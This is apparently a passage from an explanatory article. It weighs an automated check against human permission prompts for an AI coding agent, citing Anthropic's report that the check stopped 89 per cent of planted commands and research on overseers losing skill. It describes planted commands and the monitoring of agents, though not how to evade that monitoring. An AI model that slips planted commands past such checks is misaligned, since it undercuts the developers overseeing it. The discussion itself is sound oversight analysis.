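The case for automation is strongest where people already approve almost everything. The automated check stopped 89 per cent of the commands planted in Anthropic's experiment, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. For them, the alternative to an automated check is often no check. But the company concedes that automation is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

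The main objection is that people who are rarely asked may lose the ability to answer. Mitchell and colleagues draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. A developer who hears from an agent once every three hours may not know why it is requesting permission to delete a database. After a year of this, she may also have lost some of the skill needed to judge the request.

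Lost context is easier to fix than lost skill. Each request can list what the agent has done since the last one and link to the evidence, although the developer still has to read it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks to preserve their skill. These measures use some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

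The objection is more convincing as a case against removing reviews of plans and finished code, which developers do seem to read, than as a defence of frequent permission prompts. Someone who approves commands without reading them isn't following the agent's work or practising her judgement. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for lost skill also concerns people who let AI do their work, as in an early study of essay writing, rather than overseers who were asked less often. If delegating work erodes the skill, a developer could lose it even while approving every command.
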